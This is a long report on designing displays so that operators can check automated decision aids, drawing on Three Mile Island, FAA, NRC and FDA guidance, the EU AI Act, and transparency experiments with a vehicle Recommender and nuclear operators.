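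The operators at Three Mile Island did have other readings, but they misinterpreted some of them. The water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, made them think the system was filling up, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the supply alone, even with the valve open. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the water level had risen while the pressure fell. Operators there had also interfered with the emergency supply, apparently because of the rising level. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants the correct response.

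Several instruments at Three Mile Island went off-scale during the accident. A sensor that works well in normal operation may therefore be useless in the failure it is supposed to reveal, so its range has to cover the conditions that the failure would create.

### Listing the failures

Before adding data to a display, a designer can list the ways the aid might fail and ask what data would expose each one. The designer can also use the list to estimate the most errors that operators could catch. Suppose that, of every 100 errors an aid makes, 40 are miscalculations, 35 come from bad inputs and 25 are outcomes that the inputs did not determine. Operators who see only the aid's own inputs can catch at most about 40 of the 100, unless a bad input is obviously implausible. A second source for the inputs could raise that limit to 75. For an operator who overturns 5% of correct advice, this would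 raise the reliability at which checking breaks even from about 89% to about 94%, so an aid that is right 90% of the time could become worth checking.

The failures in the table below are examples, which a designer would replace with those of the real system. If a failure comes from a bad input and the data that would expose it are not independent of the aid, a clearer display of the same input won't help, and the system needs another sensor or procedure. If operators lack the skill listed in the last column, they need training or a form of the data they can already read.

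| Failure | Source of error | Data that would expose it | Independent of the aid? | Skill needed to read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Recommender leaves a reported storm out of the travel time | Calculation | The storm on the map, with its 14 minutes | No, but the input is correct, so it need not be | Adding the delay and comparing the two times |
| The snow service miscalculates from good data | Calculation | The four weather cues | No, but the cues are correct, so they need not be | Knowing how the cues translate into inches of snow |
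| The weather service reports a delay of 4 minutes instead of 14 | Input | A report from another vehicle or service | Yes, unless both reports have the same origin | Judging which report to believe |
| The Recommender uses the weights from an earlier mission | Input (setup) | The weights in use, beside the current orders | Yes, if the orders reach the operator separately | Knowing the priorities of the mission |
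| The secondary radar misplaces an aircraft | Input | The position from the primary radar | Yes for position over the ground, no for altitude | Recognising a difference too large to be normal |
| The system reports a valve as closed because it sent the command | Input (inferred, not measured) | A stem switch, acoustic detector or pipe temperature | Yes, if the sensor and its power supply are separate | Knowing how each reading changes when the valve is open |
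| A storm forms after the vehicle leaves | Outcome that the inputs did not determine | None at the time of the decision | Not applicable | Judging whether the margin allows for a surprise |

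## Planning data access before the system is built

A list of failures shows which data an operator would need to catch each one. Engineers make choices long before the display is designed that determine whether the operator can see those data. For example, if the Recommender discards the storm report as soon as it has picked a vehicle, the display cannot show the report.

### Choices that are hard to reverse

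An aid has to save the inputs it used, because fetching them again later may give different values. Suppose the Recommender compares the two vehicles at 10:00 and the operator opens the data at 10:02. If the screen loads only the latest weather, it may show a storm that nobody had reported at 10:00, and a sound calculation will look like a mistake. The operator therefore needs the inputs saved with each recommendation to check whether the aid went wrong, and the current values to decide what to do.

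The same applies to intermediate values, such as the travel time after the Recommender has added any delay. An operator who sees a storm on the map and a final travel time of 20 minutes knows at once that the aid left the storm out. If the program stores only the name of the recommended vehicle, engineers will have to change the program to recover the travel time, and in a safety-critical system they will also have to retest the program.

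The system also needs to record when each input was measured, which may differ from when it arrived. If a network delays an aircraft's position by ten seconds and the system timestamps it on arrival, the screen will show a ten-second-old position as new. Sensor clocks should also agree, because if two clocks are ten seconds apart, the sensors can appear to show the same aircraft in different places.

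Often one company supplies the aid and another builds the display. If the contract requires only a recommendation, the supplier has no duty to share the underlying data and may treat it as a trade secret. The buyer can avoid this by writing a contract that requires the inputs, intermediate values and time stamps, both at first delivery and in later versions of the software. The supplier need not hand over its source code. In the vehicle task, the two travel times, the weights and the hazards that the aid counted would be enough.

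Network capacity can rule out access to the data even when everyone agrees to provide it. Suppose an uncrewed vehicle reports an obstacle over a link that carries 100 kilobits per second. The 5-megabyte photograph behind the report would take 400 seconds to arrive. A 50-kilobyte crop of the obstacle would take four seconds, but the vehicle would have to be able to store the photograph and crop it on request. Limited screen space can also restrict access. If designers fill the display with other functions, the data may end up two menus away, where a busy operator won't look for them.

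The choice of method matters most for errors of calculation. If the Recommender adds weighted scores, an operator can trace the result back to each input. But a model that has learned from thousands of past missions may contain no number that corresponds to "travel time after the storm". The designer can still show the model's inputs and rerun it without the storm to see whether the recommendation changes, but this doesn't give the operator a calculation to check. If operators have to check the calculation, the designer can choose a traceable method or have a separate program calculate the few quantities they need, such as the two arrival times.

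The valve indicators that the NRC required after Three Mile Island provided data access late, so plants that had only a command-driven light had to add an instrument. The FAA chapter describes a different problem that was discovered late, in STARS, a radar display system for controllers. Its full and emergency versions had different interfaces, so controllers had to learn both, and in 1997 and 1998 a human factors team recommended making them match. The problem was inconsistent interfaces rather than hidden data, and the chapter doesn't give the cost or delay of the change. The argument for planning early rests more on avoiding rebuilding work than on any measured saving.

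### From a decision to the data it needs

Planners can work in a fixed order: list the decisions, list the failures, work out what data each check needs, set a time budget, write a requirement, and try it out with users. The aid that uses two kinds of radar to predict conflicts between aircraft can serve as an example.

Planning starts with the controller's decisions because they determine which errors matter. When the aid predicts a conflict, the controller decides whether to move an aircraft, which one, and when. The controller also decides whether to leave the aircraft alone when the aid predicts no conflict. People who do the work should help list these decisions. The FAA chapter describes their input as essential for defining what information a system has to provide.

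For each decision, the team then lists the ways the aid could mislead the controller, as in the table of failures for the valve, the storm and the radar. Here the secondary radar might misplace an aircraft, a radar might stop reporting, or the algorithm might combine two accurate positions incorrectly.

Each failure needs a check, and it helps to write the check as a comparison. To catch a misplaced aircraft by comparing the two radars, the controller needs both positions, the time of each, and some idea of how much the radars normally differ. If they routinely disagree by half a mile, a difference of five miles suggests an error, while 0.4 miles is normal. To catch an error in how the algorithm combined the two positions, the controller also needs the position it produced.

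This step shows what to leave out as well as what to include. A value that no check uses probably doesn't belong on the screen. The FAA chapter distinguishes data that are always available, data that users can call up, and data that users don't need.

The team should record the links from each decision to its failures, checks, data, requirements and tests, a practice engineers call traceability. If someone later proposes deleting the primary radar's position to save space, the team can look up which failure the controller would no longer be able to catch.

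### The time budget

A check is useful only if the operator can finish it and still act. The longest time available for it is

*W* − *A* − *S*,

where *W* is the warning time, *A* is the time needed to carry out the decision, and *S* is a reserve for interruptions. Suppose the aid predicts a conflict 120 seconds ahead. The controller and pilot need 25 seconds to exchange an instruction, the aircraft needs 40 seconds to get clear, and the team keeps 25 seconds in reserve. That leaves 30 seconds, which the team might divide like this:

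| Part of the check | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the prediction and selecting it | 5 |
| Waiting for the data to appear | 2 |
| Reading the positions, their ages and any missing source | 8 |
| Comparing the positions | 10 |
| Deciding | 5 |

These figures are invented, and a real team would measure them, but even rough figures show what the software has to achieve. For example, a display that takes 12 seconds to load would use up the time set aside for comparing the positions.

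If the warning came only 90 seconds ahead, controllers would have no time left for the check. The team could try to get earlier warnings, have the computer make the comparison, or tell controllers to separate the aircraft first and check the data afterwards. Acting first makes sense when a false prediction leads only to a needless turn, but it would be a bad rule for surgery. The FAA chapter advises against using a decision aid at all when there is too little time to act on a decision.

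The number of checks sets another limit. If the aid makes 40 predictions an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, checking every prediction takes 20 minutes of each hour. If the system compares the radars automatically and prompts a check only when they disagree or one is missing, perhaps four times an hour, checking takes two minutes. The controller then depends on the automatic comparison to flag the right predictions. Even a check that fits the schedule can take more time than it saves, as the break-even calculation showed.

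The team should measure the times when operators are busy. *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) describes an experiment in which people with no air traffic experience used an aid to reroute aircraft. The experimenters raised the workload by adding monitoring and messaging tasks. An unreliable aid made little difference when participants had few other tasks, but performance was worst when the aid was unreliable and the workload was high. This fits the idea that people need spare time to evaluate advice, although the experiment did not isolate the time spent checking. Novices doing a simplified task are also a poor guide to how many seconds a controller would need.

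### One requirement in full

"The controller shall have access to the radar data" is too vague to be much use as a requirement. A system could satisfy it with a log file that takes five minutes to open. A requirement for the two-radar aid might read as follows:

*When a controller selects a predicted conflict, the system shall show, within 2 seconds in at least 99% of selections, the position of each aircraft according to each radar, the age of each position, and the combined position that the aid used. The system shall name any source that is missing or more than 15 seconds old. Using this display, controllers shall correctly identify a missing or faulty source within 18 seconds in at least 90% of trials.*

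The 18 seconds consist of 8 for reading and 10 for comparing. The 15-second limit assumes each radar reports every 12 seconds and a report can take up to 3 seconds to arrive, so an older position means the system has missed an update. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds. The system can estimate its new position quite well from the old one if it flies straight, but the estimate may be badly off if it has started to turn, so the controller needs to know that the position is an estimate.

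| Part of the requirement | Failure or limit behind it | Way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data appear within 2 seconds in 99% of selections | The time budget | Time 1,000 selections under simulated peak traffic |
| Separate position from each radar | One radar misplaces an aircraft | Shift one radar's position by five miles and look for the difference on the screen |
| Combined position that the aid used | The algorithm combines good positions badly | Feed in two matching positions and a false combined one |
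| Age of each position | A delay makes old data look new | Hold one feed back by 10 seconds and see whether the displayed age rises by 10 |
| Name of any source missing or over 15 seconds old | A radar stops reporting | Disconnect one feed and time the warning |
| Controllers identify the source within 18 seconds in 90% of trials | The time budget, and the skill needed to read the data | Run trials with working controllers in a simulator |

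The first five tests check the software, and the last checks how people use it. A system can pass the first five and still fail the last, for example because the ages are in small grey type that nobody reads. If a system fails the first test, skilled controllers can't make up for it, because they would be waiting for data when they need to be reading it.

The requirement covers position but not altitude, and the display should make clear that the altitude has only one source. It also doesn't cover a conflict that the aid fails to predict, because the controller would have nothing to select. For that failure, the system would have to compare the radars continuously and alert the controller to large differences. The team should write a separate requirement for this, with a limit on false alarms.

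A prototype can expose gaps like these while they are still easy to fill. Zingale and Woroch recommend that designers work with human factors engineers to build and test prototypes during development. For the conflict aid, a mock-up that replays recorded traffic with a few planted faults would be enough. It is best tried before the contract fixes what the supplier will send. If controllers keep asking for a value that isn't there, such as the aircraft's last known turn, the buyer can still add it to the list. The FAA chapter also requires tests of the finished system in normal operation and in failure, but these acceptance tests come too late to decide what data the system should store.

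### What the FAA and nuclear guidance covers

The FAA's 2003 chapter recommends that when a decision aid uses derived or processed information, the underlying data should be visible or accessible for verification. Data that are not critical for operation need to appear only on request. It also recommends giving users printouts of the data and rules the aid used and the hypotheses it tested, which is possible only if the aid has kept them. Systems should also indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid, or when they are relying on backup data.

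These items use the word "should", which marks a recommendation in the standard. A firmer item uses "shall" to require easy access to the data that the user needs, but each project has to decide which data those are. Another item limits the display to information essential to the immediate task. Designers could cite that item to justify hiding the inputs, or the item on verification to justify showing them. The list of failures and checks gives them a more concrete basis for discussing which inputs to show.

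The FAA has approved a later revision, Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), for use in all its departments. But because the FAA lets programs tailor the standard to their own needs, a buyer who wants operators to have access to the underlying data should write that requirement into the contract rather than rely on a general reference to the standard.

Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz proposed a new automation chapter in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (2021). Their draft keeps the item on verifying derived data and adds that users should know what information an aid uses and what rules it follows to rank solutions. They point out that an aid will often lack information that a person would consider, such as the weather, and that a user who doesn't know this may trust the aid too much or mistakenly think it has broken down.

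The 2003 chapter recommends a way to check both the setup of an automated system and its input data. The corresponding sentence in the draft by Cardosi and colleagues is weaker because it mentions only the setup, although the heading and discussion still refer to input data. A supplier who reads only that sentence could provide a settings page and leave out the inputs. The draft's section on decision aids also omits the item on printouts.

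The FAA's 2019 handbook by Zingale and Woroch recommends letting users find out which factors led to a recommendation and how much weight each one had. If an aid suggests a new route mainly because of the weather, a controller who knows that a runway has just closed can see that the aid may not have factored in the closure. The handbook recommends showing this information on request to keep the screen uncluttered. It also repeats the 70% reliability threshold, which came from studies in which people also had the raw data.

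A list of factors helps with an omission like the closed runway, but not with a wrong or outdated weather report. Zingale and Woroch also acknowledge that the handbook's evidence is thin. They drew on general research, experiments with novices, and interviews with six volunteers from among the more than 400 traffic managers and other staff who had attended training workshops.

Nuclear guidance puts more emphasis on locating faults. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) presents principles for the NRC staff who review control room designs. Under these principles, displays should help operators tell whether a failure lies in the automation or in the systems connected to it. Operators should also be able to call up more information about the automation's processes than the normal monitoring display provides, including its logic and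 the basis for its reasoning.

The NRC's current review guidelines for control room interfaces, NUREG-0700, date from 2020. Cardosi and colleagues credit them for several items in the FAA draft. Under one of these items, an aid should explain what information it used and whether any required information was unavailable. This comes close to the missing-source warning in the radar requirement. The item doesn't set a time limit or distinguish a failed source from a late one.

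O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, note that the NRC guidelines' older definition of automation covered functions that people used to carry out, while the newer one also covers functions that no person was ever meant to perform. When a computer takes over a manual task, the designer can start from the instruments people used before, but if the task was never manual, the team has to derive the data from the list of failures.

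O'Hara and Higgins explain that the NRC's legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. A review guideline can influence what the staff ask about a design, but it does not require a plant to show operators any particular value.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In US medicine, access to the basis of a recommendation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from that category, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. The FDA's current guidance on the exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

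Software has to meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient.

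Software that fails the test can still be sold to hospitals as a device, under the FDA's oversight. An image-reading aid fails the first criterion no matter how clearly it shows its evidence. For other aids, the fourth criterion gives manufacturers a commercial reason to show the basis for the software's recommendations, because software that fails it can be regulated as a device.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should state its purpose and intended users, identify the medical information it needs as input, and describe in plain language how the manufacturer developed and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant information about the individual patient and other "knowns/unknowns". The most relevant information should come first,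 with more detail available as appropriate. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

Much of this describes the product in general. Suppose an aid recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the labelling lists those three inputs and reports good trial results, the doctor still cannot tell from it whether this patient's record is complete. To check that, the doctor has to see which antibiotics the software found and, ideally, a note if it could not reach another hospital's records. The recommendation about patient-specific information and unknowns therefore comes closest to giving access to the underlying data.

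The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because a clinician in a hurry has less time to weigh other information. In one of its examples, software that recommends a care pathway can pass the fourth criterion for chronic low back pain but fails it for back pain after an accident. Much as with the time budget, showing the evidence does not make a review possible if there is no time for one.

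The guidance does not specify how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. One of its examples that fails is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public event in March 2026, Deoras explained that the clinician would not have enough time to consider the basis of that prediction, but added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. A manufacturer with a borderline case could show how long the clinician has and how long the review takes.

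The FDA has no specific recommendations on usability testing for the fourth criterion either. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcription of the FDA document, the agency may ask for usability evidence if it doubts that software meets the criterion. The criterion refers to what the software is intended to enable, and the guidance sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch. The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it means that the FDA recommends something.

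The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, so software that gives one specific recommendation fails it. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation matters more when the aid names a single treatment, because with no alternatives listed, the clinician has less reason to reconsider.

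### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, instead imposes duties directly on high-risk systems. These include many AI systems that are medical devices, as well as systems for certain uses in employment, public services and other fields. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a military version of the Recommender.

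Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also include information about the input data and how the system can help explain its output.

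Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. These requirements apply where appropriate and in proportion to the risk.

Neither article specifies what data a person must see for an individual recommendation, how quickly it must appear, or how often people must catch errors. A provider could argue that an explanation of the output is enough, but an operator who suspects a bad input would need to see the input itself. Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it expressly requires a record of input data only for certain biometric identification systems, and only for inputs that led to a match. A designer who wants a snapshot of the inputs behind every recommendation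 should therefore specify one.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in the listed fields of use, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed linking the start dates to the availability of technical standards and other support, with the articles applying no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. Providers should check the consolidated text of the Act for amendments before relying on the original dates. A team has reason to decide what its system will record before the duties apply, since a system designed without the necessary records may still be in use when they do.

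## Laying out the data beside a recommendation

Once a system saves the inputs behind each recommendation, the designer has to decide where to show them on the screen. The vehicle task is a good example because a group at the University of Western Australia, in consultation with the Australian military, has built and tested several versions of its display.

### The vehicle display

The map shows the two vehicles, their routes and their scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel. On each mission it also shows four environmental factors, at most three of which lie on a route. The number beside each factor's symbol can be positive or negative, because a factor can help or hinder a vehicle. A separate window lists the same four factors in words.

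Another window shows the weights. On 40% of missions, one capability outweighs the other two together, as with 80%, 10% and 10%, and the operator only has to compare the vehicles on that one. On the rest, the weights are closer to 45%, 45% and 10%, so no single capability decides the choice, and the right vehicle is the one that does better on two of the three, by any margin.

The Recommender labels its preferred vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. It shows its reasoning in a table and three small bar graphs. Each row of the table labels the two vehicles "Better" or "Poorer" on one capability, and capabilities with higher weights have taller rows. Each graph shows the Recommender's score for each vehicle as a bar, and the shorter bar is better.

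Gegoff and colleagues called this version medium transparency. Their high-transparency version adds the Recommender's adjustments to the bars, shows symbols above the bars for the factors the Recommender counted, and outlines the better vehicle's bar in green.

### A mission with a missing symbol

Suppose an aerial and a ground vehicle are available, and the weights are 45% for time, 45% for discoverability and 10% for fuel. Three factors affect the routes, including a headwind that the Recommender misses.

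| Capability | Vehicle | Score on the map | Factor on the route | Correct score | Recommender's score | Symbol above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (45%) | Aerial | 22 | Headwind, +12 | 34 | 22 | None |
| Time (45%) | Ground | 30 | None | 30 | 30 | None |
| Discoverability (45%) | Aerial | 40 | Fog, −6 | 34 | 34 | Fog |
| Discoverability (45%) | Ground | 28 | None | 28 | 28 | None |
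| Fuel (10%) | Aerial | 35 | None | 35 | 35 | None |
| Fuel (10%) | Ground | 30 | Roadworks, +8 | 38 | 38 | Roadworks |

The Recommender scores the aerial vehicle as better on time and fuel, which carry 55% of the weight, so that vehicle becomes Plan A. The ground vehicle is better on time and discoverability under the correct scores, and those two criteria carry 90% of the weight.

On the medium display, the operator sees six final scores, and none of them looks odd. To find the mistake, the operator has to pick out the factors on the routes and redo three sums. On the high display, the operator can count three symbols on the routes but only two above the bars. The missing one is the headwind, so the operator only has to add 22 + 12. The total is 34 minutes, compared with 30 for the ground vehicle, so the operator chooses Plan B.

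A missing symbol doesn't always mean the recommendation is wrong. If the Recommender had included the headwind but not the roadworks, it would have wrongly rated the ground vehicle better on fuel, but it would still have recommended it. The researchers included harmless errors like this so that participants could not simply choose Plan B whenever they spotted a fault.

The Recommender also sometimes counts a factor but gets the amount wrong. If it added 2 minutes for the headwind instead of 12, the symbol would appear above a 24-minute bar, and the aerial vehicle would still be Plan A. An operator who only matches symbols would miss the error. The display makes an omission easier to spot than a miscalculation, which the operator can find only by comparing the numbers.

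### Two displays and two levels of reliability

Gegoff and colleagues tested the two displays on 193 people, most of them students. Each person used one display and one version of the Recommender, which was right on either 65% or 90% of missions. The researchers did not give participants these figures, but described the weaker aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the stronger one as highly reliable but not perfect. Each person completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each, and learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right.

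Averaged over both levels of reliability, the fuller display did better on several measures.

| Measure | Medium transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 |

Most of the gain in hits came from people using the 65% reliable aid. On the medium display, they had clearly lower hit rates than people using the 90% aid, but on the high display the difference was no longer significant. The paper concludes that transparency protected people against disuse of the weaker aid. This is probably right, but a hit in this experiment also required correctly judging whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people who would have chosen the right vehicle anyway but now also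 judged the information correctly.

The results for wrong recommendations were less encouraging. With the 90% aid, participants rejected 67% of them on the medium display and 65% on the high display. With the 65% aid, they rejected 76% on the high display and, judging from the reported test statistics, about 67% on the medium one. The rejection rate on the high display was therefore about nine percentage points higher with the weaker aid and two points lower with the stronger one. This may not mean that the high display helped only with the weaker aid, although *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes the experiment as showing better rejection of that aid's bad advice.

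Transparency had no significant overall effect on correct rejections, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two aids (p = 0.12). With the high-transparency display, people did catch significantly fewer of the stronger aid's errors than of the weaker aid's (65% against 76%, p = 0.02). That display may have helped people reject the weaker aid's bad advice, but the experiment doesn't establish this. There was no sign of such a benefit for the stronger aid, although that estimate is noisy because an aid that is reliable on 90% of 120 missions is wrong on at most 12.

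Participants with the stronger aid and the fuller display reached correct decisions fastest. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that these participants checked less, and people who expect an aid to be right have less reason to examine how it works. But the experiment did not track where people looked, so it can't distinguish those who skipped the information from those who read it and misunderstood it.

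### A gain from accepting good advice

The later experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used a starker contrast between displays. Its low-transparency display had no bar graphs and no "Better" or "Poorer" labels, only table rows of different heights. The 131 students used both displays and had 25 seconds for each of 200 missions. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Half the students also saw a statement of the Recommender's confidence, which made no overall difference.

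| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |

A negative c means a leaning towards accepting the advice, and participants leaned further that way with the fuller display. That shift alone would have led them to accept more of the wrong recommendations too. Instead, they accepted more of the correct recommendations and no more of the wrong ones, which accounts for the whole rise in sensitivity, their ability to tell good advice from bad.

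That is still worth having. On these figures, participants chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the low display and 86.5% with the high one. With the high display, they overturned 9% of correct recommendations instead of 14%. This raises the break-even reliability, above which people would do better to accept every recommendation, from about 84% to 89%. The same people were right on about 83% of their practice missions, which they did without the aid. Practice came first, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the aid added little until people could see how it had reached its answer.

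These results are less reassuring for designers who worry mainly about the occasional disastrous recommendation, because people accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice with either display. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports that the fuller display also improved accuracy in an experiment with time limits of 25 or 12 seconds, but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

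### Why the reviews disagree

Three reviews have tried to work out whether results like these hold more widely, and they reached different conclusions.

The most positive findings come from a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023). *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the aid and improved their situation awareness. The analysis counted quite different things as transparency, including raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm.

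van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a positive but uneven trend. They screened 1,575 articles and kept 17 experiments, all peer-reviewed and set in safety-critical work. In six of these, people responded to an aid's proposals, as in the vehicle task. Three of the six found that people accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones, and none found a change in workload. The effect on speed was inconsistent, with two experiments finding faster responses, one slower and one no difference. Results also leaned positive where people supervised automation and could step in. Where people only watched, the review could draw no clear conclusion, partly because most of those experiments did not measure performance.

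Rajabiyazdi, the most sceptical, pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), a set of slides about the same doctoral research, describes an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether hydraulic parts needed replacing. They used a machine-learning aid that explained its recommendations with a graph of the factors it had weighed, a set of decision rules, or both. The experiment found no evidence that presenting the aid's rationale improved performance, reliance, trust or workload.

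Much of the disagreement could come from which studies each review included. According to the slides, the review by Sargent and colleagues included 81 studies. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but sorted them by how many types of information the fuller display added. The slides give the most detail on the comparison between displays that differ by a single type. This is a cleaner test because it doesn't mix one added number with a complete redesign, but it leaves few studies to pool. Some studies also didn't report their results in a form usable in a meta-analysis.

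"Could not conclude that it helps" is a much weaker statement than "it doesn't help", as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the true benefit averages 0.4 standard deviations, somewhere between small and moderate, but varies across systems with a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose also that each study measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. Ten such studies would give a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.8, so a reviewer could not rule out an average benefit of zero. With 81 studies, the interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.55, and the reviewer would report a clear benefit.

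Even from the larger set, a designer could not reliably predict the effect in a new system. The effects vary so much that the next one could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.8 to +1.6. This range matters more than the average to someone about to build a display.

The choice of outcome also matters, since accuracy can rise simply because people accept more advice. If an aid is right 90% of the time, people who accept 80% of its advice at random will be right 74% of the time and catch 20% of the wrong recommendations. If a more persuasive display gets them to accept 95%, still at random, they will be right 86% of the time but catch only 5% of the wrong recommendations. Sargent and colleagues found that transparency increased dependence, so some of the accuracy benefit may have arisen this way. The vehicle experiments guard against this problem by reporting hits and correct rejections separately.

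van de Merwe and colleagues did not pool effects at all, because the studies reported their statistics too unevenly. They recorded whether each measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. That makes the result depend on sample size, which ranged from 10 to 176 people, since a small study can miss a real effect. They found no study in which decision accuracy got worse. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency lowered the correct rejection rate and left people less able to tell good advice from bad.

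Neither meta-analysis is conclusive. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that journals had favoured positive results, and the slides describe the statistical claims of Sargent and colleagues as only partial. Transparency often seems to help people use an aid's proposals, but the benefit appears to depend heavily on how designers implement it, and nobody should assume that an untested display will help.

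### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of this evidence comes from novices, since 12 of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used people with no expertise in the task. The exceptions include three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested transparency with licensed operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). The review describes these experiments in some detail.

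In two of the experiments, the automation controlled individual components. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and separate displays allowed detailed monitoring of controllers and programs. With these displays, operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more process deviations, achieved more of their goals, and rated the task as less complex. One of these experiments also varied spoken feedback from the automation. Operators reported better situation awareness when the feedback included which equipment had failed and why, but not when it included only what had happened.

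The remaining experiment gave a different result. An automated agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant while the operators monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. In the transparent condition, two additional displays showed the agent's current step, alerts, list of actions, and past and ongoing activities. Goal achievement, workload and situation awareness did not change, but operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations in the process and verified system information less often.

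van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This fits the results, and it gives a designer a good reason not to put an aid's data on a screen of its own. But the placement of the information was not the only thing that changed. Watching an agent run a start-up is also a different job from working with automated components, and the harm may have come from that.

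The operators in these experiments supervised automation rather than accepting or rejecting recommendations, so the results include no hit rate or correct rejection rate. They do show that a badly placed display can hinder even experts, who can understand what the automation is doing quite well and still overlook what is happening in the plant.

### Choosing a layout

The nuclear experiments support putting data next to whatever they explain, and so do the decision times in the vehicle task. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no bar graphs, 19.9 seconds with bars that showed only the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with bars that also showed how the aid had reached them. People apparently spent time working out where the bare scores came from. The display with the most information was quicker to use than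 the one with only final scores because it put the starting score, the adjustment and the result in the same place.

The vehicle display does less well with the comparison that exposes an omission. The operator has to notice that a symbol on the map is absent from the graph, which is in another part of the screen, and an absence is easy to overlook. A designer could put both sides of the comparison in one table, with a visible gap where the aid left something out. For the headwind mission, part of it would look like this:

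| Factor on the aerial vehicle's route | Reported effect | Effect the Recommender used |
|---|---|---|
| Headwind | Time +12 | Not counted |
| Fog | Discoverability −6 | Discoverability −6 |

The table's last column comes from the values saved with the recommendation, but the rows have to come from the weather report rather than the Recommender's own list of factors. Otherwise, a factor the Recommender had missed would have no row, and the table would still look complete. Similarly, the two-radar aid's display should keep a labelled space for each radar even when one stops reporting.

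If software can fill in this table reliably, it can also rerun the aid with the headwind included, so the operator never needs to see the error. A visible gap is most useful when someone has to judge whether the omission matters, such as when a storm just off the route may drift onto it. None of the vehicle experiments compared a labelled gap with a missing symbol, so the case for labelling gaps rests on reasoning and on official guidance that systems should indicate missing data.

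Some evidence favours graphics over text. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions and lower workload in their study to icons and bars, and note that studies without these benefits typically explained the aid's reasoning in text. van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which fuller messages from a robot raised workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading. However, these are comparisons between different studies, and both displays that Gegoff and colleagues tested in 2023 used graphics. A short label such as "Not counted" is still clearer than an icon that the operator has to memorise.

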